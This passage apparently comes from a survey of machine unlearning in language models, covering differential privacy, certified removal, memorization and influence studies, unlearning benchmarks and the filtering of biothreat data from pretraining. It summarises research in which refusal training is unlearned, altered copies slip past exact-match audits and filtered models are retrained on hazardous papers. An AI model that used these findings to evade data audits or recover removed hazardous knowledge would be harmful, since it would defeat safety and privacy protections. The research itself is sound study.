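VaultGemma comes close to being such a model. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model essentially doesn't learn it, but if many sequences contain information about the fact, the model can generally provide it. VaultGemma therefore has some general knowledge, though it is limited. According to the technical report, it scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without differential privacy and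 6% for a GPT-2 model from 2019.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on AI topics, most of them more recent than GPT-2 (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026). About 43% of the factual claims in its articles were correct, compared with 28% for GPT-2 and 52% for a similar model trained without differential privacy. But VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on recent science topics.

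A fact may have to appear in a large number of sequences before a private model learns it. Ramesh and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, a pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even at 60 repetitions. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2, presumably because each of its training steps averaged over about half a million sequences, so the added noise mattered less. A private model can therefore lack a fact that several documents state and still have plenty of knowledge that deleting any one document would not remove.

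### A fact in 500 documents

A toy calculation shows how far the two goals can diverge. Suppose that 500 documents state the capital of a small country and nothing else in the training data implies it. A model that has never seen the fact guesses correctly 1% of the time. Treat this initial guess as worth ten documents. After *n* documents that state the fact, the probability that the model answers correctly is then

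(*n* + 0.1) / (*n* + 10)

The curve is invented, but any curve that rises quickly and then flattens would lead to the same conclusion. The operator deletes 1, 50 or all 500 of the documents, and in each case has a certificate with ε = 0.1 for the whole set.

| Documents deleted | Retrained model is correct | Certificate allows | Model that never saw the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 97.9–98.2% | 1% |
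| 50 | 97.8% | 97.6–98.1% | 1% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 0.9–1.1% | 1% |

When one document is deleted, a method that made the model forget the capital would violate the certificate. The retrained model is wrong about 2% of the time, and the certificate allows the unlearned model to be wrong at most 1.1 times as often, or about 2.2% of the time.

Only the result in the last row would satisfy someone who wants the fact removed, and it requires a complete list of the documents that state the fact. If a search finds only 490 of the 500 documents, a model retrained without those 490 still answers correctly about half the time. A realistic case would be worse, because the model may be able to infer the answer from other documents.

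Yoon and colleagues would accept the first two rows as successes. They argue that if the information is in the remaining data, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to use it. That is a reasonable answer to an author who has withdrawn one document. But someone who considers the fact dangerous needs the knowledge removed, and the certificate only covers the removal of training data.

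### The order of training

Many uncertified unlearning methods for language models are *local*, which means they use only gradients computed on the forget set, because going back over the retain set would take too much compute. Yu and colleagues show that such methods can't in general reach the retrained model, even when the forget set is complete, because they don't account for the order of the model's training stages.

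Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Training has two stages, with datasets A and B. Each stage fits its own data while keeping the weights θ close to those from the stage before:

minimize ‖*X*θ − *y*‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here *X* contains the inputs, *y* contains the correct outputs, and μ sets how strongly training keeps the new weights close to the previous weights θ_prev. Two models train on the same data, one on A and then B, the other on B and then A. They end with slightly different weights, and Δ₀ is the difference.

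The operator now runs gradient ascent on both models with the same forget set. Subtract one model's update from the other's, and the correct outputs cancel. After *t* steps the difference between the models is

Δ_*t* = (*I* + *M*)^*t* Δ₀, with *M* = (2η/*k*) *X*_fᵀ*X*_f

where *I* is the identity matrix, *X*_f holds the *k* inputs in the forget set and η is the step size. In any direction that *M* stretches by a factor λ, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + λ at every step. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. Ordinary training goes downhill and, with small enough steps, shrinks such gaps. Gradient ascent goes uphill and enlarges them.

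Yu and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, Δ₀ almost surely has a component in one of these growing directions. The two models' predictions on new data therefore diverge exponentially. After enough steps, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

Retraining in the two orders would also produce two different models, so each unlearned model could be given its own target. Even then, at least one would eventually miss its target, because the unlearned models keep moving further apart while the targets stay fixed. The theorem may not apply in practice, though, because it guarantees failure only after a certain number of steps, and nobody runs gradient ascent for that long, since it wrecks the model.

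For this reason, Yu and colleagues also ran experiments with five Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last and the other three stages always in the same order. All four versions would thus have the same target, the model retrained without the refusal data. They then tried to unlearn the refusal data with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

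The versions diverged within a few steps of unlearning. After one pass of gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell by 14.9 in the version that learned refusals first and by 2.9 in the version that learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when refusals came last. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. Some versions diverged even though their predictions were almost identical before unlearning, so an operator couldn't have spotted the problem by testing them beforehand.

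In a smaller experiment that bears directly on knowledge removal, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe questions, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They tried all six orders of the three kinds of answer, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the alternative wording became less likely too. Whether forgetting spread beyond the examples listed for removal therefore depended on the training order as well as the unlearning method.

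Yu and colleagues' result does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, or certified procedures with more access to the data or model. It therefore does not apply to SISA, for example. The theorem is about gradient ascent on linear models, and the experiments remove fine-tuning data, which is a much smaller task than removing something from the original training. The unlearned models were too far apart to all match one retrained model, but Yu and colleagues did not compare them with actual retrained models, so the experiments don't show how far any particular model was from that target. Within these limits, an operator cannot use only the forget set, ignore the training history and still match the retrained model.

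### Guarantees for whole topics

None of this rules out a different guarantee, designed for topics from the start. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, propose one. They treat a topic as a probability distribution over examples. Let *p*₁ be the unwanted distribution, *p*₂ the one to keep, and *p* the distribution of the training data after editing. They ask for

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) ≥ α and KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*) ≤ ε

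The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) measures how much worse *p* predicts unwanted examples than *p*₁ does, as an average difference in log-probability. The edited data should represent the unwanted topic poorly and everything else well. Here ε limits the damage to everything else and is unrelated to the ε of certified removal.

Allouah and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the best predictor for the edited data distribution *p* has an average loss on the unwanted topic at least α − δ₁ above the lowest possible, where δ₁ is the divergence between the inputs alone. If unwanted examples differ from the rest mainly in their inputs, and much less in how the right answers depend on those inputs, δ₁ can make up most of α, leaving only a small guaranteed increase in loss.

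How much removal is possible depends on how different the two topics are. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues derive the exact trade-off. Write *K* for KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂). An operator can reach α = *K* with no damage at all, by making the edited data look exactly like *p*₂. Going further costs at least

ε = (√α − √*K*)²

If *K* = 2, reaching α = 2 carries no penalty and reaching α = 4.5 carries a penalty of 0.5. If the topics overlap so much that *K* = 0.02, deleting every unwanted example achieves almost nothing, and reaching α = 2 carries a penalty of about 1.6. Dangerous and ordinary virology may well overlap this heavily.

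Allouah and colleagues also asked how many of the unwanted examples an operator has to delete. Their selective method first removes the examples that look least like the data to keep. When the distributions are similar, random deletion has to remove about *n*₁(1 − √(1 − α)) of the *n*₁ unwanted examples, ignoring constants, and selective deletion about *n*₁(1 − (1 − α)^(1/4)). For α = 0.75, that would be 50% with random deletion and 29% with selective deletion.

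On real data, selective deletion had a smaller advantage over random deletion, and the results looked much like the toy calculation. Allouah and colleagues tested a classifier for toxic comments, with comments containing any of five swear words as the unwanted topic. These comments made up 8.6% of the training data. The classifier caught about 88% of the toxic comments that contained these words, and this hardly changed until 80% of the swearing comments had been deleted from its training data. With random deletion, they had to remove 95% to lower this to about 70%. In a collection of text messages, the share of spam that a filter caught fell to 60% after selective deletion of 70% of the spam, or random deletion of 90%. For photographs of cats, halving an image classifier's accuracy took 50% deletion when selective and 80% when random. These were small classifiers, retrained after every deletion.

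This approach handles large forget sets, and it measures distance from the unwanted topic directly, so a retrained model that still knows the topic no longer counts as a success. But the operator still needs to identify the unwanted examples, and any that the search misses are treated as data to keep. The guarantee covers only average loss, so a model could predict virology papers much worse on average and still reproduce the one protocol that raised concern. The operator also has to retrain on the edited data, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

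*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the divergence with a test in which someone receives data and has to decide whether it came from the edited distribution or the unwanted one. For each rate of false alarms, there is a lowest rate of misses that any test can achieve. Pandey and Kulkarni require these error rates to be low when the edited distribution is compared with the unwanted one and high when it is compared with the one to keep. For instance, an operator might require edited and unwanted data to be at least as easy to tell apart as two standard bell curves whose centers are two units apart. A test that divides those curves halfway between their centers is wrong about 16% of the time in each direction.

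Their guarantee implies the one by Allouah and colleagues, and they prove what is achievable for several families of distributions, including Gaussian, Poisson and some other bell-shaped ones. They also find that random and selective deletion both fall short of what is theoretically possible. They again assume that an earlier process has identified the unwanted samples, and none of these families describes text. Applying either guarantee to a language model would require estimating how much two bodies of writing differ, such as those on dangerous virology and on the rest of biology.

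## Measurements of what one document contributes to a model

The accuracy curve for the small country's capital was an illustration, but researchers have measured how much of real models' knowledge depends on particular documents. Some train models with and without a document and compare them. Others count the documents that support a fact, or estimate from a trained model which documents an answer depends on.

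### With and without one document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, take the most direct approach. They compare models that trained on a document *x* with models that did not:

mem(*x*) = E[ *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S* ] − E[ *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* not in *S* ]

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A* is the training algorithm, and E is an average over many subsets and training runs. *M* measures performance on *x*, for instance the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. The difference is the document's *counterfactual memorization*. The second term is the average performance of models trained without *x*, so the score is roughly how much performance on *x* should fall if an operator removes *x* perfectly.

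Suppose models trained on the page with the woman's phone number complete the number correctly with probability 0.90, and models trained without that page do so with probability 0.01. The score is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so nearly all of this ability comes from the page. Now suppose another page gives the capital of France. Models answer "Paris" with probability 0.99 whether or not they trained on that page, because many other pages contain the fact. The score is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, even though the models give the capital more reliably than the phone number.

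Random differences between training runs hide the effect of a single document, so comparing one model trained with the document to one trained without it isn't enough to measure that effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models, each with about 112 million parameters, on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Every model received a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and the other 300 were not. This let the researchers use the same 400 models to score every document.

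On the news collection, the models correctly predicted about 48% of the tokens in articles they had trained on and 31% in new articles. Unusual text, including tables, passages in capital letters and mixtures of languages, had the highest scores. Reports of specific events tended to have the next highest. Formulaic articles scored low. One notice about stock options had a score of 0.036, compared with 0.65 for an announcement in capital letters.

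Near-duplicates lower an article's score, and among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. If an article has three near-duplicates, a random quarter of the data that lacks the article still has a 58% chance of containing at least one of them. In tests of recitation, however, more copies make a model more likely to recite a passage. A model may therefore recite a much-copied passage word for word even though each copy has a low score, and deleting one copy would change very little.

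Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a training article improved predictions on other articles. For most test articles, no single training article made a noticeable difference. The largest effects were between nearly identical articles. For example, training on a report of a Butterball turkey recall improved accuracy on that report by 0.21, but on another outlet's report of the same recall by only 0.036.

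These models were small even by the standards of the time, and they went through their data 60 times. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, and memorization grew with every pass, so the scores themselves probably don't apply to large models. Training hundreds of versions of a large model to check would take too much compute. For language models, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less compute. For image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a measure based on how sharply the loss curves around an example. The measure helped to identify when a model had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

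### Facts and the documents that support them

Counting documents takes much less computation than training models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several training collections for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same collections.

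BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of documents added about ten percentage points on average. If a single fact with 10,000 documents followed the same curve, deleting half of them would lower accuracy by about three points, and deleting nine-tenths would lower it by about ten. Deleting just one would change accuracy by far too little to measure.

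People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the supporting documents, and its accuracy fell, which suggests that the documents matter. But the counts of matching documents are rough. In a check of 300 questions with one matching document each, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

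Models have improved a great deal since 2022. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviewed later research and concluded that larger models do better on average but still often fail on rarely documented knowledge.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Influence functions work in the other direction. They start from a finished model's answer and estimate which documents made it more likely, without any retraining. Suppose a developer gives a document *z* slightly more weight in training, by an amount ε. If *f* measures the answer, for instance by its log-probability, and θ\* are the trained weights, the effect is

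d*f*/dε = −∇*f*(θ\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the document's gradient, adjusts it for the curvature *H* of the total loss to give the change in the weights, and converts that into the change in the answer that would result. With *N* training documents, setting ε to −1/*N* corresponds to deleting *z*. The resulting weight change is almost the same as the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use for certified removal.

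*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent, and analyzed models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text to the training data would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. In their plots for eight questions to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. No single text raised an answer's probability nearly enough to make it likely, so they concluded that the model had learned the answers from many texts together.

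The influence was still unevenly distributed. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But Grosse and colleagues searched millions of texts, so the top 1% contains tens of thousands.

Larger models depended less on shared wording. One test answer was a joke in which Justin Bieber, as prime minister of Canada, makes Nickelback the official government band. For a model with 810 million parameters, a post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination had an influence of 2.57. For the largest model, the influential texts were mostly satire and parody, such as a piece about Brexit with an influence of 0.096. For well-known quotations, however, the most influential texts always contained the exact passage.

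Word order also mattered. A made-up sentence such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" strongly influenced the model's ability to complete it. The reversed version, which began with Pfaff's name, had much less influence, and that influence apparently came only from the name itself. Counting the documents that mention two names together may therefore overstate how many help the model with a particular question.

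### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with reasoning. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved short sums, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

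For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to an intermediate step in other documents that had little influence, so the answers to the reasoning questions weren't simply missing from the data.

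The documents that most influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Text or code explaining how to find a slope was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

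The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents that are important for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics. One of their results also seems to point the other way, because for the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. They suggest this is because a model has to see a fact several times to memorize it. A factual answer may therefore depend on particular documents without depending on any single one.

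Training on data that looks unrelated to a skill can improve that skill. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, and the models then learned language, code and mathematics better. Someone searching for all the documents that contribute to a mathematical skill would probably overlook this kind of data.

All of this assumes that influence functions identify the right documents. They estimate the effect of a small change near the finished weights, so they can miss larger reorganizations during training. Grosse and colleagues also left out parts of each network, most of the training data and all later fine-tuning. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that it performed poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change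 in a model's weights need not lead to a corresponding change in its behavior.

Ruis and colleagues checked their version by retraining. Removing the most influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. The rankings therefore seem informative, at least for fine-tuning, but it would be a mistake to treat the scores as precise forecasts of the effects of deletion.

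### How much room a model has for one document

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize about each document. Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their estimate holds at this size, the model can memorize about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training text. A page of a thousand tokens would then get about 2 bits on average, but a random ten-digit phone number takes about 33. The model can memorize the number only if the page gets far more than an average share of the capacity.

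Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text fit this picture. They gave models the first half of short passages and checked whether the models could complete the rest. Models trained on small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on large, fully deduplicated datasets did hardly better on training passages than on passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from general knowledge of language. The capacity estimate depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would leave even less room for each page.

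In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) investigated which texts contribute more than their share to a model. They planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Each text appeared between zero and 256 times, a number chosen at random. Texts planted 64 times therefore differed systematically from those planted zero times only in the number of copies, so a single model was enough to measure the average effect of copying, without training hundreds of others.

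Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. A model trained on 100 billion tokens memorized a password that appeared once more strongly than a model trained on 500 billion tokens did. Wei and colleagues also trained six further models with the texts planted at different phases of training, and found that the models could forget texts that appeared early and never again. Even the larger training set was only a thirtieth of the size of the one Morris and colleagues mention, so a single appearance may have even less effect on a commercial model. But the experiment varied the number of copies of the same text, and its main results don't show how a model combines many *different* documents about the same subject.

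### Recitation and reasoning in the weights

If memorized passages and general skills used different parts of a network, an operator might be able to remove the passages without listing any documents. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do use partly different parts. Merullo and colleagues broke some of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components and estimated how strongly the average loss over many texts curves in the direction of each one. This curvature is low for a component that matters only for a few memorized passages, because most texts hardly depend on it, and high for one that many texts use. The researchers then removed low-curvature components from three layers and compared the model's performance before and after.

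| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The effect on facts was in between, and it was largest for rare facts. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the results on document counts, since many texts mention a country's largest city.

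The arithmetic result fits less well with the idea that models solve sums by general procedures. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model went through the same steps as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorized many sums or calculated them with specialized components that few other tasks use. Their edit also provides little evidence about data removal, because a model that has stopped reciting a passage may still contain information about it.

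### Why the scores don't add up

Most scores for individual documents measure the effect of changing one document while the rest stay the same. A request to remove knowledge usually concerns many documents, and their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

In the earlier example of 500 documents that state a country's capital, deleting one lowers the model's accuracy by about 0.004 percentage points. Deleting all 500 lowers it by 97 points, not the roughly 2 points found by multiplying the effect of one deletion by 500, because each document has little effect only while the others remain. Adding up influence function scores would lead to the same error, since this treats every further deletion as having the same effect as the first.

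If only one of the 500 documents has to be removed, a low memorization score therefore justifies leaving the model unchanged, as Triantafillou and colleagues suggest. The score doesn't justify this if all 500 have to be removed. For a large forget set, the operator needs to know the effect of removing the whole group, which usually requires training a model without it.

### What this predicts for the three requests

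The phone number is still the easiest case, provided the operator finds every page that contains it. If it appeared only once in a very large training set, the model may never have learned it, in which case there would be nothing to remove. If it appeared on hundreds of pages, deleting only the page the woman found would probably have little effect on the model.

Each copy of a famous novel may have a low score because there are so many others, but a model trained without any copies or long quotations would have no source for long passages of the exact wording. It could probably still learn the main characters and the plot from reviews and fan sites, as it could other well-documented facts. The plot of an obscure novel would be more like the phone number, since few other documents describe it.

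Know-how about pathogens includes rare details, textbook facts and practical skills. A detail that only a few papers report probably depends on those papers, so deleting them could remove it, unless the model can work it out from the remaining data. Textbook facts appear in far more documents. Practical skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, may draw on methods described throughout biology and in other subjects, in which case deleting the virology papers would weaken them much less. This last prediction is the least certain because it extends results about simple mathematics to laboratory work, which none of these studies measured.

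## Experiments with models trained without the data

To test predictions like these, researchers can train a model without the documents and check what knowledge it still contains. The results also help them decide whether such a model is a suitable standard for knowledge removal. Full retraining is expensive, so the experiments use either small models or small collections of documents that researchers add to an already trained model.

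### Invented authors

For TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune an already trained language model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it unlearn some of the authors. This forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, according to *OBLIVIATE* (2025). To make the reference model, they fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the other authors, with the same settings, as *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes. They don't have to repeat the original training, because its data shouldn't contain any facts about the invented authors.

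MUSE, a 2024 benchmark for removing whole documents in copyright cases, also compares unlearned models with one fine-tuned on the retain set. This shortcut is riskier with real text, because if the pretraining data included a novel or reviews of it, the reference model would contain knowledge of the novel too.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how close a model is to the reference, not how little it knows. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which still uses the score, explains how it is calculated. For each question about a forgotten author, researchers compute a "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities the model assigns to reworded correct answers and to altered, wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. The score is the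 test's p-value, so a high score means that the test detects no clear difference between the two models. *Revisiting the Past* reports the score only in an appendix, because it was often so low for every method that it was little help in comparing them.

The reference model gives some of the correct answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model's responses revealed facts about the forgotten authors. The model trained on all the authors revealed such facts in 98.25% of its responses to direct questions. The reference model, which was trained without data on the forgotten authors, did so in 23.75%. When the questions left out the author's name and other identifying details, the figures were 15.6% and 3.6%.

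Some of these answers are easy to guess. Asked about the gender identity of an invented Taiwanese author, the reference model correctly answered that she is a member of the LGBTQ+ community. Other answers were less obvious, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the model inferred them from similarities between the authors. GPT-4 tends to repeat details when it invents people. In a similar project, it gave nearly 40% of its fictitious professors the same graduation year, 2010, until the researchers changed their instructions. A model trained on most of TOFU's authors could learn such patterns and use them to guess facts about the others. The judge may also have been too strict. Kim and colleagues told it to flag only facts that a model could not plausibly give without having seen the answer, yet it flagged nearly a quarter of the responses from a model that had not seen the answers.

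Models trained with the four fine-tuning methods for unlearning that Kim and colleagues tested revealed the facts in 0% to 8.5% of responses to direct questions. These rates are lower than the reference model's, which is better for removing knowledge but a sign that the methods went too far for removing data. Kim and colleagues also measured the average per-token probability that the reference model assigned to each response. It was 0.86 for the reference model's own responses and at most 0.05 for those of the four methods, so the methods' low rates came with answers that a retrained model would almost never give.

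### Facts that several documents share

Real documents share more information than TOFU's profiles of fictitious authors do. For example, a newspaper and Wikipedia may report the same earthquake. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this situation. It consists of five documents about 120 fictitious professors, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. All five documents describe the same 60 professors, and each also describes 12 that the others don't. One of the documents is the forget set.

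Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on all five documents and another on only the four to be retained. They also tried nine versions of existing unlearning methods on the first model. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's answers match the wording of the correct ones.

| Questions about | Before unlearning | Retrained model | Nine unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
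| Professors only in the deleted document | 83.8 | 5.2 | 24.3–55.1 |
| Professors in all five documents | 98.6 | 98.3 | 33.5–74.0 |
| Professors only in the other documents | 88.7 | 84.8 | 50.7–69.6 |

The retrained model lost nearly everything that only the deleted document contained and almost nothing that the other documents repeated. The unlearning methods did worse on both counts. Their scores in the last row are low partly because Jeung and colleagues kept running each method until that score fell below 70. But most methods lost a larger proportion of the facts that the deleted document had in common with the others than of the facts that appeared only in the others, although neither should have changed.

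DUSK assumes that the request is to remove data. Someone who wanted all knowledge of the 60 shared professors removed would have to consider the retrained model a complete failure. The benchmark also separates facts from wording. After unlearning, a model should retain the shared facts but no longer be able to recite the deleted document's sentences about them.

Shared facts also complicate privacy audits. Jeung and colleagues point out that even a model retrained without a document may not respond to it as it does to other unseen text, because it has learned many of the document's facts from other sources. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that has unlearned the document will respond to it like unseen text.

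### Text that survives its own deletion

Models can also reproduce a passage word for word after it is deleted from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) retrained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

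The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues looked for the source of a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment's first steps on an open model with a billion parameters. Many of the passages that model could complete were software licenses and other standard text. A search for exact copies of a license would miss a copy with a different year in the copyright line.

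Stricter deletion worked much better. When Liu and colleagues removed every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed one, the new models completed only about 1% of the list. Most of these completions continued an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model creatively reinvented a passage, so a model's ability to recite a long, distinctive text is still good evidence that it trained on something very similar.

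A dishonest developer could exploit the weakness of exact searches. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took three texts too recent for the models to have seen, including an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and made 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced so many tokens at random that no copy shared a long sequence with the original, so a publisher searching the fine-tuning data for the original wording would have found nothing. After brief fine-tuning on copies in which half the tokens were random, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the texts verbatim.

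The choice of forget set therefore matters more to the novelist than the method of unlearning. A model retrained without the exact text of the novel could still recite passages it learned from slightly different copies.

### Filtering out a whole topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a topic rather than individual texts. Researchers from EleutherAI, which develops open language models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used data filtering, which excludes documents based on their content rather than on who supplied them.

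O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, they had a language model extract candidate terms from papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark, then kept the terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology. Documents with at least two of the terms go on to the second stage, a small language model trained to distinguish threat-related text from other text. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

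The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents. In a second phase, called annealing, they trained on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered versions. The strong filter removes every document that the list of terms catches, without using the second filtering stage. The weak filter does the same for the web text but uses both filtering stages for the annealing data. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so other documents replaced the ones removed by filtering.

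For their tests, O'Brien and colleagues first had to make WMDP's biology questions harder to guess. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, and three language models each got at least half of the questions right when given only the four options. The researchers removed the questions that all three models got right this way, which left 868. In a second test, they never showed the model the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own and counted the most likely one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

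| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

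When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They did better than chance on multiple choice, which may reflect leftover knowledge or remaining shortcuts for choosing between options. The general scores hardly changed. Each column describes a single model, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that contained no threat-related biology. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

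O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models were far more resistant than unfiltered models that had unlearned the subject after training, some of which quickly recovered it even when the further training was on ordinary Wikipedia text. A model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning, so this resistance is evidence that the knowledge is really missing. But they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, since somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They expect finding good training material to be the harder problem.

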